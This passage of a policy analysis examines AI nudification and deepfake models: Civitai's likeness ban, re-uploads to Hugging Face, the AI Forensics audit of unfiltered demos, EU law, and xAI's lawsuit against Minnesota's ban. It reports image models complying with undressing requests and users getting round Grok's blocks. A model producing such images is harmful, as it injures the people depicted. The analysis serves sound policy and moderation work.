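TechTactician's *6 Sites Like Civitai* reports that in April 2026 Civitai moved all its mature content to a second site and kept the original address for the rest. It attributes the split largely to payment processors. *The creator-first Civitai alternative*, a sales page from the competitor Sogni, adds that the mature site takes only cryptocurrency. Both sources are weak, but they agree on the split. If they are right, the payment companies separated their business from sexual content but did not end Civitai's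 trade in it.

### Where the deleted models went

Some users had started saving models before Civitai announced the ban, organising on the chat service Discord as soon as the company said it was under pressure from its payment processor. Civitai then removed many models sooner than they expected. Maiberg reported that one member told the group there were "many thousands" they could no longer back up. On a Telegram channel for non-consensual pornography, users urged each other to download what they could and complained that the models had already gone.

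Two months later, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* traced more than 5,000 of the deleted models to Hugging Face. Wagner and Cetinic had given the reporter a list of the deleted models with each file's digital fingerprint, and the reporter looked them up in an index that the archivists had built.

The uploaders had given the files generic names such as "Test model", so searching Hugging Face for a celebrity's name would not find them. A user needed the separate index to learn who a file depicted. The same fingerprints could have helped Hugging Face find the files, at least until the uploaders adapted.

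| What was counted | When | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai (Hawkins and colleagues) | December 2024 | 34,439 |
| Adapters flagged as a real person on Civitai (Wagner and Cetinic) | January 2025 | 33,804 |
| Models of real people that Civitai deleted (404 Media) | After the ban in May 2025 | At least 50,000 |
| Deleted models found on Hugging Face (404 Media) | July 2025 | More than 5,000 |

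The third number is much higher than the first two, but growth could explain most of the difference. At December's rate of 2,400 uploads a month, the total would have reached about 46,000 by late May. Creators may also have left the relevant tag off some models.

About one in ten of the deleted models had therefore reappeared on a single hub within two months. This is a minimum for how many survived, since it leaves out other sites and private copies. The models averaged 430 downloads each, so even if 99% of downloaders had since deleted their copies, an average of four copies per model would remain. Downloads varied widely between models, though, and some obscure ones may have disappeared.

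Some of the re-uploaded files stayed on Hugging Face for nearly five months despite several removal requests, according to *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025). In July 2026 researchers were still finding models there that would make sexual deepfakes, according to *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* (Moon, 2026).

Many Civitai users took their models to Tensor.Art, another site for sharing models and making images. In July 2025, Tensor.Art also restricted pornographic and celebrity models, "temporarily" and because of pressure from payment processors, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*. That pressure had reached a second commercial site within two months. It works less well on volunteers who give files away, because they have no card-processing account to lose.

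Nobody seems to have published a later count of the 50,000. But users of the message board that Cui and colleagues followed were still using adapters of particular people in early 2026. Nearly all the explicit models there came from an archive of deleted files.

### What the ban left on Civitai

The ban covered models of real people but not general models for making sexual images. Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai in late 2025 and found 37,075 models rated not safe for work for the early versions of Stable Diffusion alone. They describe Civitai as by far the most prominent source of models that specialise in sexual content, including variants of the newer open-weight video generators.

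Some of these general models are closer to nudification than an adapter of an actress is. One of the 30 most downloaded adapters in Wagner and Cetinic's data advertised nudification in its name and had 363,060 downloads. It did not reproduce a specific person, so a ban on likenesses would not cover it.

Civitai removed the adapters that reproduced a victim's likeness, but models that supplied the sexual content could stay. This gap matters more now that newer editing models can work from one photograph, without an adapter of the person.

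The rule is also hard to enforce for people who aren't famous. Maiberg notes that an automated system can't recognise a private person's face as belonging to someone real. A moderator would have the same problem with an adapter that had an invented name. Civitai can respond to a complaint, but the person depicted would first have to find out that the model exists.

### Whether making models harder to find reduces abuse

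Before the ban, someone could search Civitai for a name, look at samples, and download the adapter or use it on the site's own generator for permitted images. Afterwards, they had to know about an archive, find the right file and run it elsewhere. The high ratio of downloads to uploads suggests that these extra steps matter. Most users relied on models made by a few thousand people, and many may have lacked the hardware or patience to train their own.

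Creators lost very little money from the ban. Tips for all the celebrity models in the Oxford study came to almost 1.5 million Buzz, or about $1,500, roughly four cents per model. Recognition may have been a better reward, as Wagner and Cetinic describe a Civitai leaderboard for creators of celebrity models. An anonymous file called "Test model" does not earn its maker that recognition.

Kamachee and colleagues argue that such obstacles reduce harm even when determined people can get past them. They compare the problem to digital piracy, citing research in which removing links to pirated material from search results increased legal sales by 11% to 14%. They add that many people who make sexual deepfakes are minors, who may be easier to deter.

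The comparison is only partly convincing. Someone who can't find a pirated film can buy it, but there is no lawful version of a non-consensual nude. Some users will give up, while others will go to a nudification site, which is easier to use than Civitai was. The argument is stronger for people who wanted a good likeness of a particular celebrity, since a nudification site doesn't necessarily offer the same range of poses and scenes.

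There is some evidence that the ban hurt regular producers at first. One prolific creator on the Telegram channel wrote that losing the models "really affect[s] me". Maiberg called the ban a major blow but did not expect it to slow such people for long, because the original makers could upload their models elsewhere. No study has compared the number of abusive images before and after the ban, so its effect on victims is unknown.

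### Lawful likenesses and the problem of consent

The ban also removed models that had nothing to do with sexual abuse, including those used for fan art and self-portraits. Two of the deleted models that reappeared on Hugging Face depicted Vladimir Putin, whom people might well want to caricature.

Civitai told users that it had often spoken about the value of likeness content and knew many would be frustrated by the ban. It said it had to comply to stay accessible to the public and keep paying creators. It also said it was working with other companies on ways to verify consent, which might allow some models to return, but it gave no date.

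Claims of consent had already caused trouble in the bounty system. Ghosh and colleagues found four requests in which users said the person was themselves or their spouse. One of these users identified the woman in the pictures as his wife only after others had questioned the request. Some of these claims may have been true, but Civitai could not check them, and the wife had no way to confirm or deny what was said about her.

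*Facial Recognition*, a proposal on Civitai's feedback board, would have moderators compare faces in images with those of known people. Anyone depicted could verify their identity and refuse all use of their likeness. Because people would have to know about Civitai and give it a picture of their face to be protected, the proposal would help a celebrity with an agent but do little for a student who has never heard of the site.

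Hawkins and colleagues suggest the opposite default, in which a hub would demand evidence of consent before hosting a model of anyone. That seems the better rule. It would allow self-portraits and models of people who had consented, and exclude nearly everything Civitai deleted, since the researchers found no sign of consent in the models they examined. It would not bring back the Putin models, because satirists rarely have their subject's permission. A hub could make an exception for politicians, but this would also admit models of female politicians who are already targets of sexual deepfakes. Ding and colleagues cite a 2024 investigation that found such deepfakes of 26 members of the US Congress, 25 of them women.

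## Hugging Face: moderation of hosted models and demos

Users uploaded more than 5,000 of the models that Civitai had deleted to Hugging Face, a far larger hub that researchers, universities and companies use for all kinds of machine learning. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), an audit for the European nonprofit AI Forensics, reports that Hugging Face held more than 2.9 million models and 1.5 million demos by July 2026.

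Hugging Face stores model files, which people can download and run wherever they like. It also runs demos, which it calls Spaces. A Space is a small program that someone has written around a model, and visitors use it for free in a web browser while it runs on Hugging Face's computers.

Hugging Face has much more control over a demo than over a model file. If it deletes a file, people keep the copies they have already downloaded, as they did after Civitai's ban. When a visitor uses a demo, the photograph, the written request and the finished picture usually all pass through machines that Hugging Face provides. It could check any of the three, refuse particular requests, or switch the demo off for everybody. The visitor never receives the weights, so they have nothing to run once the demo is off. Someone with suitable hardware can often download the same model and start again, but free demos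 appeal to people because they avoid this work.

### What the rules forbid and how the company applies them

ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, reproduces parts of Hugging Face's content policy. The policy restricts sexual content "created without explicit consent" and any sexual content involving minors. Clear violations are "subject to immediate action", and the company reserves the right to moderate other material, treating consent as "a core value".

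This wording fits a nude picture on a model's page better than a file that could produce one. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* describes AI systems as among the hardest things for a platform to govern, because they can contain content and also be open-ended tools. GitHub, a site where programmers share code, has a rule for tools that bans projects "designed for" making sexually explicit media of people without their consent, as well as projects that encourage or suggest this use. GitHub also considers how a project is configured and marketed. An adapter with an explicit name and innocent sample pictures would clearly break this rule. At Hugging Face, a moderator has to base the case against the file on the pictures somebody will make with it.

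Journalists at the news site Transformer read Hugging Face's policy as covering such files, and the company has removed some of them, so the policy's wording may not be the main obstacle. In 2025, Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reported dozens of models for making pornographic images of female celebrities. A year later, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* found that Hugging Face still hosted many others. One user had more than a dozen adapters for making fake nudes of people in and around politics, including sitting members of Congress. Most of the accounts from the earlier investigation still seemed to be open, although the company had removed some or all of their files.

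Hugging Face seems to moderate other kinds of model in the same piecemeal way. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that in October the company took down a language model whose maker had advertised it for cyberattacks. It left up other models by the same maker that had their safeguards removed, and models by other people with similar advertising. The company did not explain the difference. Its staff may deal with the item in a complaint without examining the rest of the account.

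Uploaders can restrict access themselves by gating a model, which requires people to accept conditions before downloading it, or by tagging a page as not for all audiences. Hugging Face explains that the tag brings up a notice, which visitors can dismiss with one click or turn off permanently in their settings. Gating may help a careful developer who wants to know who has the model, but it does little about abusive adapters, because the person who wants to share the file also decides whether to gate it.

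People who disagree with a moderation decision can write to Hugging Face or go to a certified out-of-court settlement body, according to ConductAtlas. This mainly helps uploaders whose work the company has removed by mistake.

### Australia obtains a change in the terms

Australia introduced the most specific duty on uploaders. eSafety (2024) defines a "model distribution platform" as an online service that offers machine-learning models and lets users upload them. eSafety's *Online Safety (Designated Internet Services—Class 1A and Class 1B Material) Industry Standard* (2024) covers these platforms. It took effect in December 2024 and applies to foreign companies as far as they serve people in Australia.

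eSafety had learned of Australians downloading models from hubs like Hugging Face and using them to make child sexual exploitation material, some of it showing real children and survivors of abuse. It raised its concerns with the company. In November 2025, eSafety announced that Hugging Face had changed its terms of service. All account holders must now take steps to minimise the risk that people will use their models to make child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. If Hugging Face learns of a breach, it must enforce the terms or risk the same maximum penalty as a nudification service.

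This gives the regulator a definite requirement to enforce, and it applies before any harm occurs. But the new term covers only children and terrorism. The standard behind it also covers extreme violence, other crime and drugs, but would not normally cover a fake nude of an adult. The company also has to enforce the term only when it becomes aware of a breach, so it has little reason to look for breaches.

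Read literally, the term could still affect ordinary image editors. Someone who publishes an editor that undresses anyone in a photograph, with no check on age or content, has not minimised the risk to children. By the following summer, many popular demos had no such check.

### What AI Forensics tested

Bouchaud and Semenzin ran three tests, each meant to cover something the previous one missed. For the first, they collected the most-liked demos in 14 task categories on 25 June 2026, up to 100 in each. They then had a language model search the source code of those that produce images or video for any sign that the author had added a check on visitors' submissions or the demo's output. Only 3% of the demos checked their output, and none checked text prompts or input images. There were nearly 500 of these demos, according to a letter from the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026),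 so about 15 had a check. Most of the checks used a filter that comes with Stable Diffusion and returns an error when it detects an explicit image.

A missing filter matters little unless the models can make such images, so the researchers tested the models behind the demos that Hugging Face ranked highest for image editing. They gave each model a single, undisguised request to undress a woman in an AI-generated picture, and seven of the nine complied.

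Finally, to learn what visitors ask for, the researchers published their own image-editing demos, which recorded each submission and returned only an error message. Over a week they collected 1,081 different submissions in 33 languages and had an AI model classify them. The audit reports the results as percentages, from which approximate numbers can be calculated.

| Submissions | Share | Approximate number |
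|---|---|---|
| All | | 1,081 |
| Sexual | 73% of all | 789 |
| Seeking to undress or sexualise the person shown | 83% of sexual submissions | 655 |
| Of these, aimed at women | 95% | 622 |
| Targeting a minor | 6.7% of sexual submissions | 53 |

About 61% of all submissions were therefore attempts to undress or sexualise someone in a picture. Only 3.6% of requests involved a recognisable person, so the targets were very different from those of the celebrity adapters on Civitai.

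The researchers also found articles on Hugging Face that compared undressing services by price and by how well they preserved the person's face. These work as shopping guides, much like the lists that turn up in search results.

### How much the audit establishes

The code review measures only the safeguards that the demos' developers added. A demo can also send its pictures to another company's server, which may have its own filter, and a model can refuse a request because of its training. A language model may also misread code, although it seems unlikely to have missed hundreds of filters. The 3% figure counts filters that developers wrote, not demos that Hugging Face removed, so The Next Web's *The EU is banning nudify apps* misreads the result when it says that Hugging Face enforced its policy on only 3% of the tools.

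Nine models are too few to estimate how many of the models on the site would comply, but these nine power the demos a visitor is most likely to see. The researchers tested the models directly, so a filter in a demo could have blocked the picture, though the first test makes this improbable.

The results on visitors need more caution. Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73% a lower bound because they did not advertise their demos as sexual. That inference is reasonable for demos advertised as sexual, but not for image-editing demos in general. People who want to remove a background can use many well-known products, while people whose requests those products block may try every unfamiliar demo on the list. A new, unknown demo could therefore receive a larger share of sexual requests than a popular one that developers visit to try the latest model.

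The error message may also have raised the figure. Visitors presumably expected a working tool, and when it failed, some will have reworded their request and tried again. Removing duplicates would not necessarily remove these reworded requests. The researchers deliberately recorded no accounts or internet addresses, which protected visitors but makes it impossible to know how many people made the 789 sexual submissions. A few submissions may have come from people who were only checking whether the demo had a filter.

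The age classification is probably the least certain part. The researchers checked a sample of the AI model's decisions by hand but give no error rate. If the model had wrongly labelled 2% of the roughly 740 other sexual submissions as targeting a minor, about 15 of the 53 would be mistakes. It could also have missed some children. The same error rate would hardly affect the 73%. A follow-up note, *Automated Detection of NCII Capability* (Bouchaud and Faddoul, 2026), reports that the queries targeted children in "up to 4.5% of cases", slightly less than the 4.9% of all submissions that the audit's figures imply.

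Nobody knows how many of the photographs showed real people. Users of an AI hub are more likely than most people to upload an AI-generated image of a woman, and some may have uploaded photographs of themselves or a consenting partner. If half of the 655 requests involved invented people, at most about 330 were attempts to make NCII. The uncertainty matters less for the submissions involving children, because many laws also cover sexual images of invented children.

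Even allowing generously for all this, hundreds of attempts in one week is a lot for a few unknown demos. The audit is strong evidence that people use unfiltered editors on Hugging Face for abuse, but weak evidence of how much abuse the whole site produces, because the researchers had no traffic figures for other people's demos.

### How Hugging Face responded

AI Forensics sent its findings to Hugging Face before publishing them on 28 July. According to the Joint Economic Committee's letter, which cites Wired's report, Hugging Face acknowledged a "gap" in the safeguards that some developers of image-editing tools had adopted and said it was working on the problem. It also said filtering requests or scanning outputs across the platform would not be technically possible.

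Senator Maggie Hassan, the committee's senior Democrat, sent the letter. She asked what review a demo goes through before it becomes public, how many demos Hugging Face had found that could make NCII, how many it had removed, and whether it had ever tried the filtering it called impossible. Answers were due by 20 August, but none seem to be public.

In France, Sarah El Haïry, the High Commissioner for Children, referred the matter to the European Commission, the police portal for reporting illegal online content, and the media regulator Arcom (Loupia, 2026, *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*). The Commission said it was examining the findings and pointed to the Digital Services Act and the AI Act (Brandstätter, 2026, *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content*).

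Bouchaud and Faddoul disputed that the technical obstacle was so large. They found that 83% of the 55 image-editing demos trending on the site, or about 46, ran on Gradio, a free toolkit for building demos. Gradio normally gives each demo an interface that other programs can use, so a tester can submit a picture automatically and examine the result.

Bouchaud and Faddoul's prototype checks whether the output is sexual and whether the face still matches the one in the input. The second check is needed because a sexual image counts as non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) only if it depicts a particular person. In August the system found several demos on Hugging Face that would undress an arbitrary person, so the company's moderation was still missing some of them. Bouchaud and Faddoul give no error rates. They note that the threshold for a matching face is arbitrary, that a nudity detector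 misses pictures that sexualise someone who is still dressed, and that the system can't recognise a celebrity's face if the user supplied no photograph.

This answers only part of the company's objection. Hugging Face had said only that inspecting every picture a demo makes was impossible. But occasionally testing demos from outside is much easier, and it would be enough to find the ones that need a filter.

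In September the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion and promised to keep it an open platform (Taha (2026), in *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face in $12.93 billion deal*). Whatever the technical difficulties, the company will find it hard to argue that it can't afford this kind of testing.

### What the Digital Services Act requires of a hub

The Digital Services Act is the EU's 2022 law on companies that carry or store other people's material. A hosting service, meaning a company that stores material for its users, is not liable for illegal content that users upload as long as it doesn't know about the content and removes it promptly once it does. Member states may not impose a general duty on hosting services to monitor everything they store. But a hosting service must let anyone report illegal content, handle those reports carefully, and give uploaders reasons when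 it removes something.

A hub that shows its users' uploads to the public is also an online platform, so it has extra duties. It must give priority to reports from officially recognised organisations, known as trusted flaggers, and suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content. Small companies are exempt from most of these extra duties, but a company with an annual turnover above €10 million does not qualify as small. Transformer reports that Hugging Face's revenue has reached a rate of $100 million a year.

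Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU have the heaviest duties, including regularly assessing the risks their service creates for society, and the European Commission supervises them directly. According to Taha, Hugging Face has gained about 18 million users worldwide since 2016, so it is probably well below the threshold, although visitors without an account also count. If it is below the threshold, a national regulator would take the lead, which would be Arcom for a company with its main European base in France.

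It is harder to determine which uploads are illegal. The clearest case is a fake nude of a real person on a model's page. A 2024 EU directive requires member states to make it a crime to produce such material and make it public, though they have until June 2027 to put this into national law. An adapter that can generate the same picture is a less clear case, because the file itself contains no picture. Unless a national law forbids the adapter itself, a host may not have to act on a report about it, and the rule on suspending repeat offenders may not apply. Hugging Face can still remove the adapter under its own policy.

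### Who provides a demo under the AI Act

A demo includes an interface as well as a model, so it doesn't raise the question of whether the EU's ban covers model weights alone. If the activity is commercial, the demo's author is most naturally the provider, because they choose the model, write the interface and publish the result under a username.

Hugging Face supplies the computers that run its users' demos but usually neither chooses the model nor writes the code, so it is probably not the provider of those demos. It would be the provider of any demo its own staff publish, and there would be a good case for treating it as one if it offered a ready-made page where visitors could use an image editor that a user had uploaded. The company might also count as a distributor, the Act's term for a business that makes someone else's system available in the EU. But Article 5 forbids placing a system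 on the market, putting it into service and using it, and doesn't mention distribution, so being a distributor would not bring Hugging Face under the ban.

Because the AI Act also leaves the liability protection for hosts in place, the ban is most likely to affect Hugging Face indirectly. Since 2 December, a commercial author who offers an unfiltered demo that undresses people on request has probably been supplying an unlawful system. If someone reports that demo with evidence of what it does and Hugging Face leaves it up, the company may lose its protection. A tool like Bouchaud and Faddoul's could produce many such reports. No court has tested whether the ban and the liability rules combine in this way, but if they do, the company would have a strong reason to check demos before others report them.

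According to The Next Web, defenders of open source argue that a repository is not a nudification service, and that holding it responsible for what users do would mean holding GitHub and every cloud company responsible too. This argument is persuasive when Hugging Face only stores a file with many uses, but weaker when it hosts a demo. A cloud company rents a computer to a customer and usually has no part in finding the customer's visitors, whereas Hugging Face runs the demo's model for free, lists it in a public catalogue and ranks it against similar demos. Asking Hugging Face to look at what the top demos in its catalogue do is a modest demand.

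### What each kind of moderation would catch

Hugging Face could respond to reports, search the text that accompanies models, test demos, or check the pictures that demos return, and each measure would catch different things.

| Measure | What it would catch | What it would miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal on notice | Files and demos that somebody has found and reported | Anything whose victims don't know about it | Staff time, and the searching that falls to victims and journalists |
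| Scanning names and descriptions | Openly labelled adapters, articles that rank undressing services | Files with generic names, general image editors | Little computing, some staff time to review false matches |
| Automatic testing of demos | Public demos that undress a test picture | Private demos, those that can't be queried automatically | Running each demo again whenever it changes |
| Default check on outputs | Sexual images from any demo that keeps the check | Downloaded models, demos whose authors remove the check | Computing for every image, some lawful images blocked |

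Removal on notice takes the company the least effort because other people find and report most of the files. It suits a file that targets one person, when that person has found out about it. It has worked badly as the main method, since journalists were still finding whole collections a year after their first reports.

Scanning descriptions takes little effort and would have caught the adapters of politicians, whose filenames showed which pornographic base model they worked with. Hawkins and colleagues found Civitai's celebrity models in a similar way. But uploaders can change a name in seconds, and some disguised their files by calling them "Test model". Scanning also can't identify a general image editor, because its description may accurately say only that it edits photographs.

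Moderators might be able to catch models with disguised names by inspecting their files. *Detecting inappropriate material used to train AI image generation models* (2026) proposes a way to tell whether someone has fine-tuned an image model on inappropriate pictures without having to generate such pictures, which matters when the output could be illegal even for a moderator to make. The method would combine several kinds of evidence, including the model's parameters, but it still needs controlled experiments.

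A default check on outputs would do the most to address the requests that AI Forensics recorded. Suppose it stopped 90% of attempts to sexualise the person in a picture and wrongly blocked 1% of ordinary edits. These error rates are assumptions. Out of 1,000 submissions with the same mix as in the audit, it would stop about 545 of the 606 attempts and block about three of the 270 ordinary edits. The check would need a limit on repeated attempts, because if each one had an independent 10% chance of getting through, someone who tried ten times would have about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once.

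The extra computing is probably manageable. A diffusion model runs its network once for every step, while a filter examines the finished picture once. If a model takes 30 steps and the filter takes as much computing as one step, the check adds about 3%. For a fast model that needs only four steps, it would add 25%, though a filter is usually much smaller than the model it checks.

The burden on lawful users is harder to estimate. A filter that blocks all nudity would also block consensual erotic work and some medical and artistic images. A filter that blocks nudity only when the face in the output matches the one in the input would allow pictures of invented people made without a photograph. It would still block people from making nude edits of their own photographs, so authors with a legitimate reason could apply for an exemption and explain how they collect consent.

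Hugging Face is right that it can't easily impose one filter on code that users write however they like. But it has owned Gradio since 2021 and could build the check into the part of the toolkit that displays pictures, on by default. That would reach roughly four-fifths of the trending image-editing demos once their authors updated them. Some authors would deliberately remove the check, and Hugging Face could review those demos first.

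## Grok and Minnesota's law: a ban applied to a general tool run by its owner

Hugging Face can argue that it isn't responsible for the output of most demos on its site because other people write them. Elon Musk's AI company xAI can't make that argument about Grok, because it makes the chatbot and its image tool, Grok Imagine, runs both itself, and offers them on Musk's social network X. Users never receive the weights, so every request for a picture passes through xAI. This makes xAI as well placed as any company to stop a general tool from undressing people in images.

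### Three million images in eleven days

In the winter of 2025–26, X introduced a feature that let users edit a picture with Grok and post the result with one click. Grok also had a "spicy mode" for explicit material. xAI said in court that Grok Imagine was designed "so that anyone can use it" and produced results in seconds.

The anti-sexual-violence organisation RAINN estimated for Minnesota's lawmakers that about 65% of the images Grok made in the feature's first 11 days were photorealistic and sexualised. That is some 3 million images, or 190 a minute, and about 23,000 of them appeared to show children. By these figures, Grok made about 4.6 million images in total. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) repeats RAINN's estimate.

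The 3 million figure counts "sexualised" images, which can include someone in a bikini, and some of the people shown may have been invented or have agreed, so it is not a count of NCII. But even if only one in ten was abusive, Grok would have made about 27,000 abusive images a day, more than Cui and colleagues counted in 41 days on the message board they studied.

Malaysia and Indonesia blocked access to Grok, and European regulators opened investigations. In January, xAI announced that it had stopped the Grok account from editing images of real people to show them in bikinis, underwear or other revealing clothes (Levy and Ortutay, 2026, *xAI sues Minnesota over law banning AI 'nudification' tech*). It also promised to block such edits wherever local law forbids them.

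So xAI took at most a few weeks to change what Grok would do for all users. At the average rate in RAINN's figures, each day of delay meant about 270,000 more sexualised images.

It is harder to say how well the restrictions worked. Apple had rejected Grok's first update as insufficient. By late July, xAI reported that it had suspended 50,000 accounts in 2026 and sent more than 70,000 reports to the US clearing house for child sexual abuse material, and that there had been 244 arrests. These totals include the worst weeks of January, so they don't show how far abuse fell afterwards, though they do show that xAI could see what its users were doing, which a developer of open weights cannot. xAI itself alleges that some users got round Grok's blocks to make sexual images of people without their consent, and it has begun suing them, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota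 law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026).

### What House File 1606 forbids

Minnesota's legislature was already considering a ban on such tools. At a hearing in February, three women testified that a man they had trusted for years had made sexual images of them and of dozens of other women. One said he had taken a family photograph from her private Facebook account. The House passed the ban, House File 1606, by 132 votes to 1, and the Senate passed it by 65 to 0 (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison files opposition to latest X.AI attempt*, 2026). The governor signed it on 7 May, and it took effect on 1 August.

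The text is short. Under the Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606*, anyone who "owns or controls" a website, application, software, program or other service must not let a user access, download or use it to nudify an image or video, and must not nudify one on a user's behalf. To nudify means to alter or generate an image so that

1. it shows an intimate part that the original image of an identifiable person did not show, and
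2. it is so realistic that a reasonable person would believe the intimate part belongs to that person.

The law takes its definition of "intimate part" from Minnesota's statute on sexual assault, which lists the primary genital area, groin, inner thigh, buttocks and breast. That statute was written about touching, and its list is broad when applied to pictures because it includes the inner thigh and doesn't distinguish between men's and women's breasts. The attorney general's office thinks the law covers an edit that puts a fully clothed person into a Speedo. The European ban, by contrast, leaves out swimwear that covers the intimate parts.

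The attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use, so a thousand successful edits could cost a company up to $500 million. Grok made about a thousand sexualised images every five minutes during those 11 days, but that count is worldwide and includes images the law doesn't cover. The person depicted can also sue for up to three times the actual damages, plus punitive damages, legal fees and a court order. The law also bans advertising or promoting a service that does these things, which would cover affiliates and video makers who bring customers to undressing sites, even if they have no control over the software.

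Minnesota's law has no exception for consent or for a company that tried hard to prevent the result. Good safeguards can keep a general tool lawful under the European ban, but they help in Minnesota only if they work every time. Texas chose a milder rule in 2025. Levy and Ortutay explain that a site or app owner there is liable if it knew the person had not consented, or if it fails to remove the image promptly once told.

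### Whether the law covers a model that people download

The law covers more than online services, because its text includes the words "software", "program" and "download". A company that sold a desktop program with an undress button would break the law as clearly as a website with the same button.

A file of weights is a harder case, as it is under the European ban, because the law doesn't mention models. A court might count weights as software if the developer publishes them with the code that runs them, but it would then have to consider the law's one exemption, for tools that require the user's "technical skill". The law defines this as substantial technological or artistic skill and judgment in directing, shaping or controlling the output.

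Suppose someone spends an afternoon installing an open model and then types a one-line request. Installing the model took some skill, but shaping the picture took almost none, so the exemption, read literally, wouldn't apply. A court that also counted the installation would exempt many open models, at least until someone released an easy installer for them.

The attorney general's office gives Photoshop as an example of a tool that people may still use. This exemption makes sense only if it applies to individual features rather than the whole program. It fits painting a body by hand, which takes skill, but if Photoshop's generative fill could undress people, using it would take no more skill than using Grok.

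The phrase "owns or controls" is harder to apply. A developer may own the copyright in its weights but has no control over copies on other people's computers. If ownership alone is enough, the developer could owe up to $500,000 each time a stranger misuses a copy. If the law requires control, the developer probably stops being liable for a copy once someone downloads it. The person running the model then controls it, but someone who makes an image alone at home isn't letting a "user" do anything, and the law has no separate offence of making one. The law might apply to volunteers on message boards who fulfil strangers' requests, because they control a program and nudify images for someone else.

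A hub that runs a demo for visitors fits the wording much better, because it controls the website and lets people use it. However, the law doesn't override Section 230, the federal rule that generally protects online services from liability for material that others provide. That rule would probably protect a hub that stores a stranger's file more than a company whose own model generates the image.

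### xAI's objections and the state's answers

xAI sued on 27 July, arguing that the law violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech. It accepts that Minnesota may forbid distributing fake nudes of real people without their consent, but says the law "extends far beyond that goal". This is mainly an overbreadth challenge, which asks the court to strike down a law because too many of its applications are unconstitutional compared with its legitimate ones. xAI can therefore win even if the state could lawfully punish many of the images Grok made. But it has to show that the bad applications are numerous, and a few odd examples won't do.

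The two sides disagree about whether the law regulates speech. The attorney general's office says that the law regulates a feature of a tool, and that any speech belongs to the users. It cites a federal appeals court that compared selling devices that break copyright locks to selling lock picks for burgling bookshops, which the court distinguished from reading the books. The office adds that xAI can't represent users who want to nudify people, since xAI bans and sues them.

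xAI replies that the law depends on what the pictures show. If the court agrees, it will probably apply strict scrutiny, under which the state must use the least restrictive means of achieving a compelling interest. If the court instead treats the law as neutral about content, the state need only show that it serves a substantial interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. xAI seems to have the better argument here, because nobody can tell whether Grok has broken the law without looking at the picture. The state's answer is that the Supreme Court has upheld some rules that require a look at the speech, and that its law would survive strict scrutiny anyway.

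*Satire and other valuable images.* xAI objects that the law has no exception for political, artistic, journalistic, scientific, educational, medical or religious work. One of its examples is a picture of a male politician as a shirtless strongman. The state says that the law fully exempts satire because it covers only images that a reasonable person would believe. But the state also says the picture is acceptable as long as nobody makes it with an automatic tool, which suggests that a realistic version from Grok would break the law even if the context made the joke obvious.

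The law forbids Grok to make a nude image of someone even when that person asks for it, and xAI objects to this. The state answers that a consenting adult can take a photograph. That covers most private uses, but not a patient who wants to see the likely result of breast surgery. This is probably xAI's best objection, because an exception for proven consent, like the one in the European ban, would do victims little harm.

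*Liability without fault.* xAI complains that a company can break the law without knowing or intending it, even if it forbids nudification and enforces that rule. Such a company has a reason to block many lawful pictures to be safe. The state cites xAI's own figures for suspended accounts and reports, and says that a company able to count the abuse so precisely can't disclaim responsibility for it. That is a fair criticism of xAI but less persuasive as a defence of the law, which would treat a company with one failure in a million requests the same way, apart from the size of the penalty.

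xAI argues that Minnesota could rely on its existing deepfake statute and the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act. The state compares this to putting out buckets while the leak continues, since those laws apply mostly after someone has shared an image. Somebody also has to find the image first, and RAINN told lawmakers that more than half of victims don't know who made the images of them. The state also argues that the harm occurs when the image is created, because Grok has then already shown it to the person who asked for it. I think this is the state's most convincing point, and it applies equally to images that people make on their own computers, which this law mostly doesn't reach.

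The US Department of Justice intervened on 18 August. *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the department argued that Minnesota's law reaches further than federal law and warned that heavy state rules could slow the AI industry. The department took no position on whether to suspend the law. A state law is not invalid merely because it goes further than federal law. The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act concerns publication and removal, so a company could obey both that act and Minnesota's law. Gizmodo's *DOJ Throws Support Behind xAI's Fight Against Minnesota AI Nudification Ban* describes the department's complaint about a patchwork of state rules, which is mostly a policy argument for Congress to consider.

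### The law is on hold

Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law before it took effect. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) cites xAI's delay in seeking emergency relief. xAI asked for it nearly three months after the governor signed the law and three days before the law took effect, which suggested that the harm was not immediate. The state had made the same point by comparing xAI with the opponents of Minnesota's ban on prediction markets. The governor signed that ban later in May with the same starting date, and its opponents sued early enough to get a ruling before August.

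On 4 September Frank also refused a preliminary injunction, which would have suspended the law while the case continued. He found that the balance of harms "tips steeply in favor of the State" (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban*, 2026), but he did not decide whether the law violates the First Amendment (MLex, 2026). Within days he refused to suspend it during an appeal too (Miller, *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI 'nudify' law during appeal*, 2026).

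Frank had refused to put the law on hold during the appeal, but the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, did so on 2 October. Its one-sentence order gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026), so we can't infer much from it. The judges may think xAI is likely to win, or they may only want to keep things as they were while they consider a hard question.

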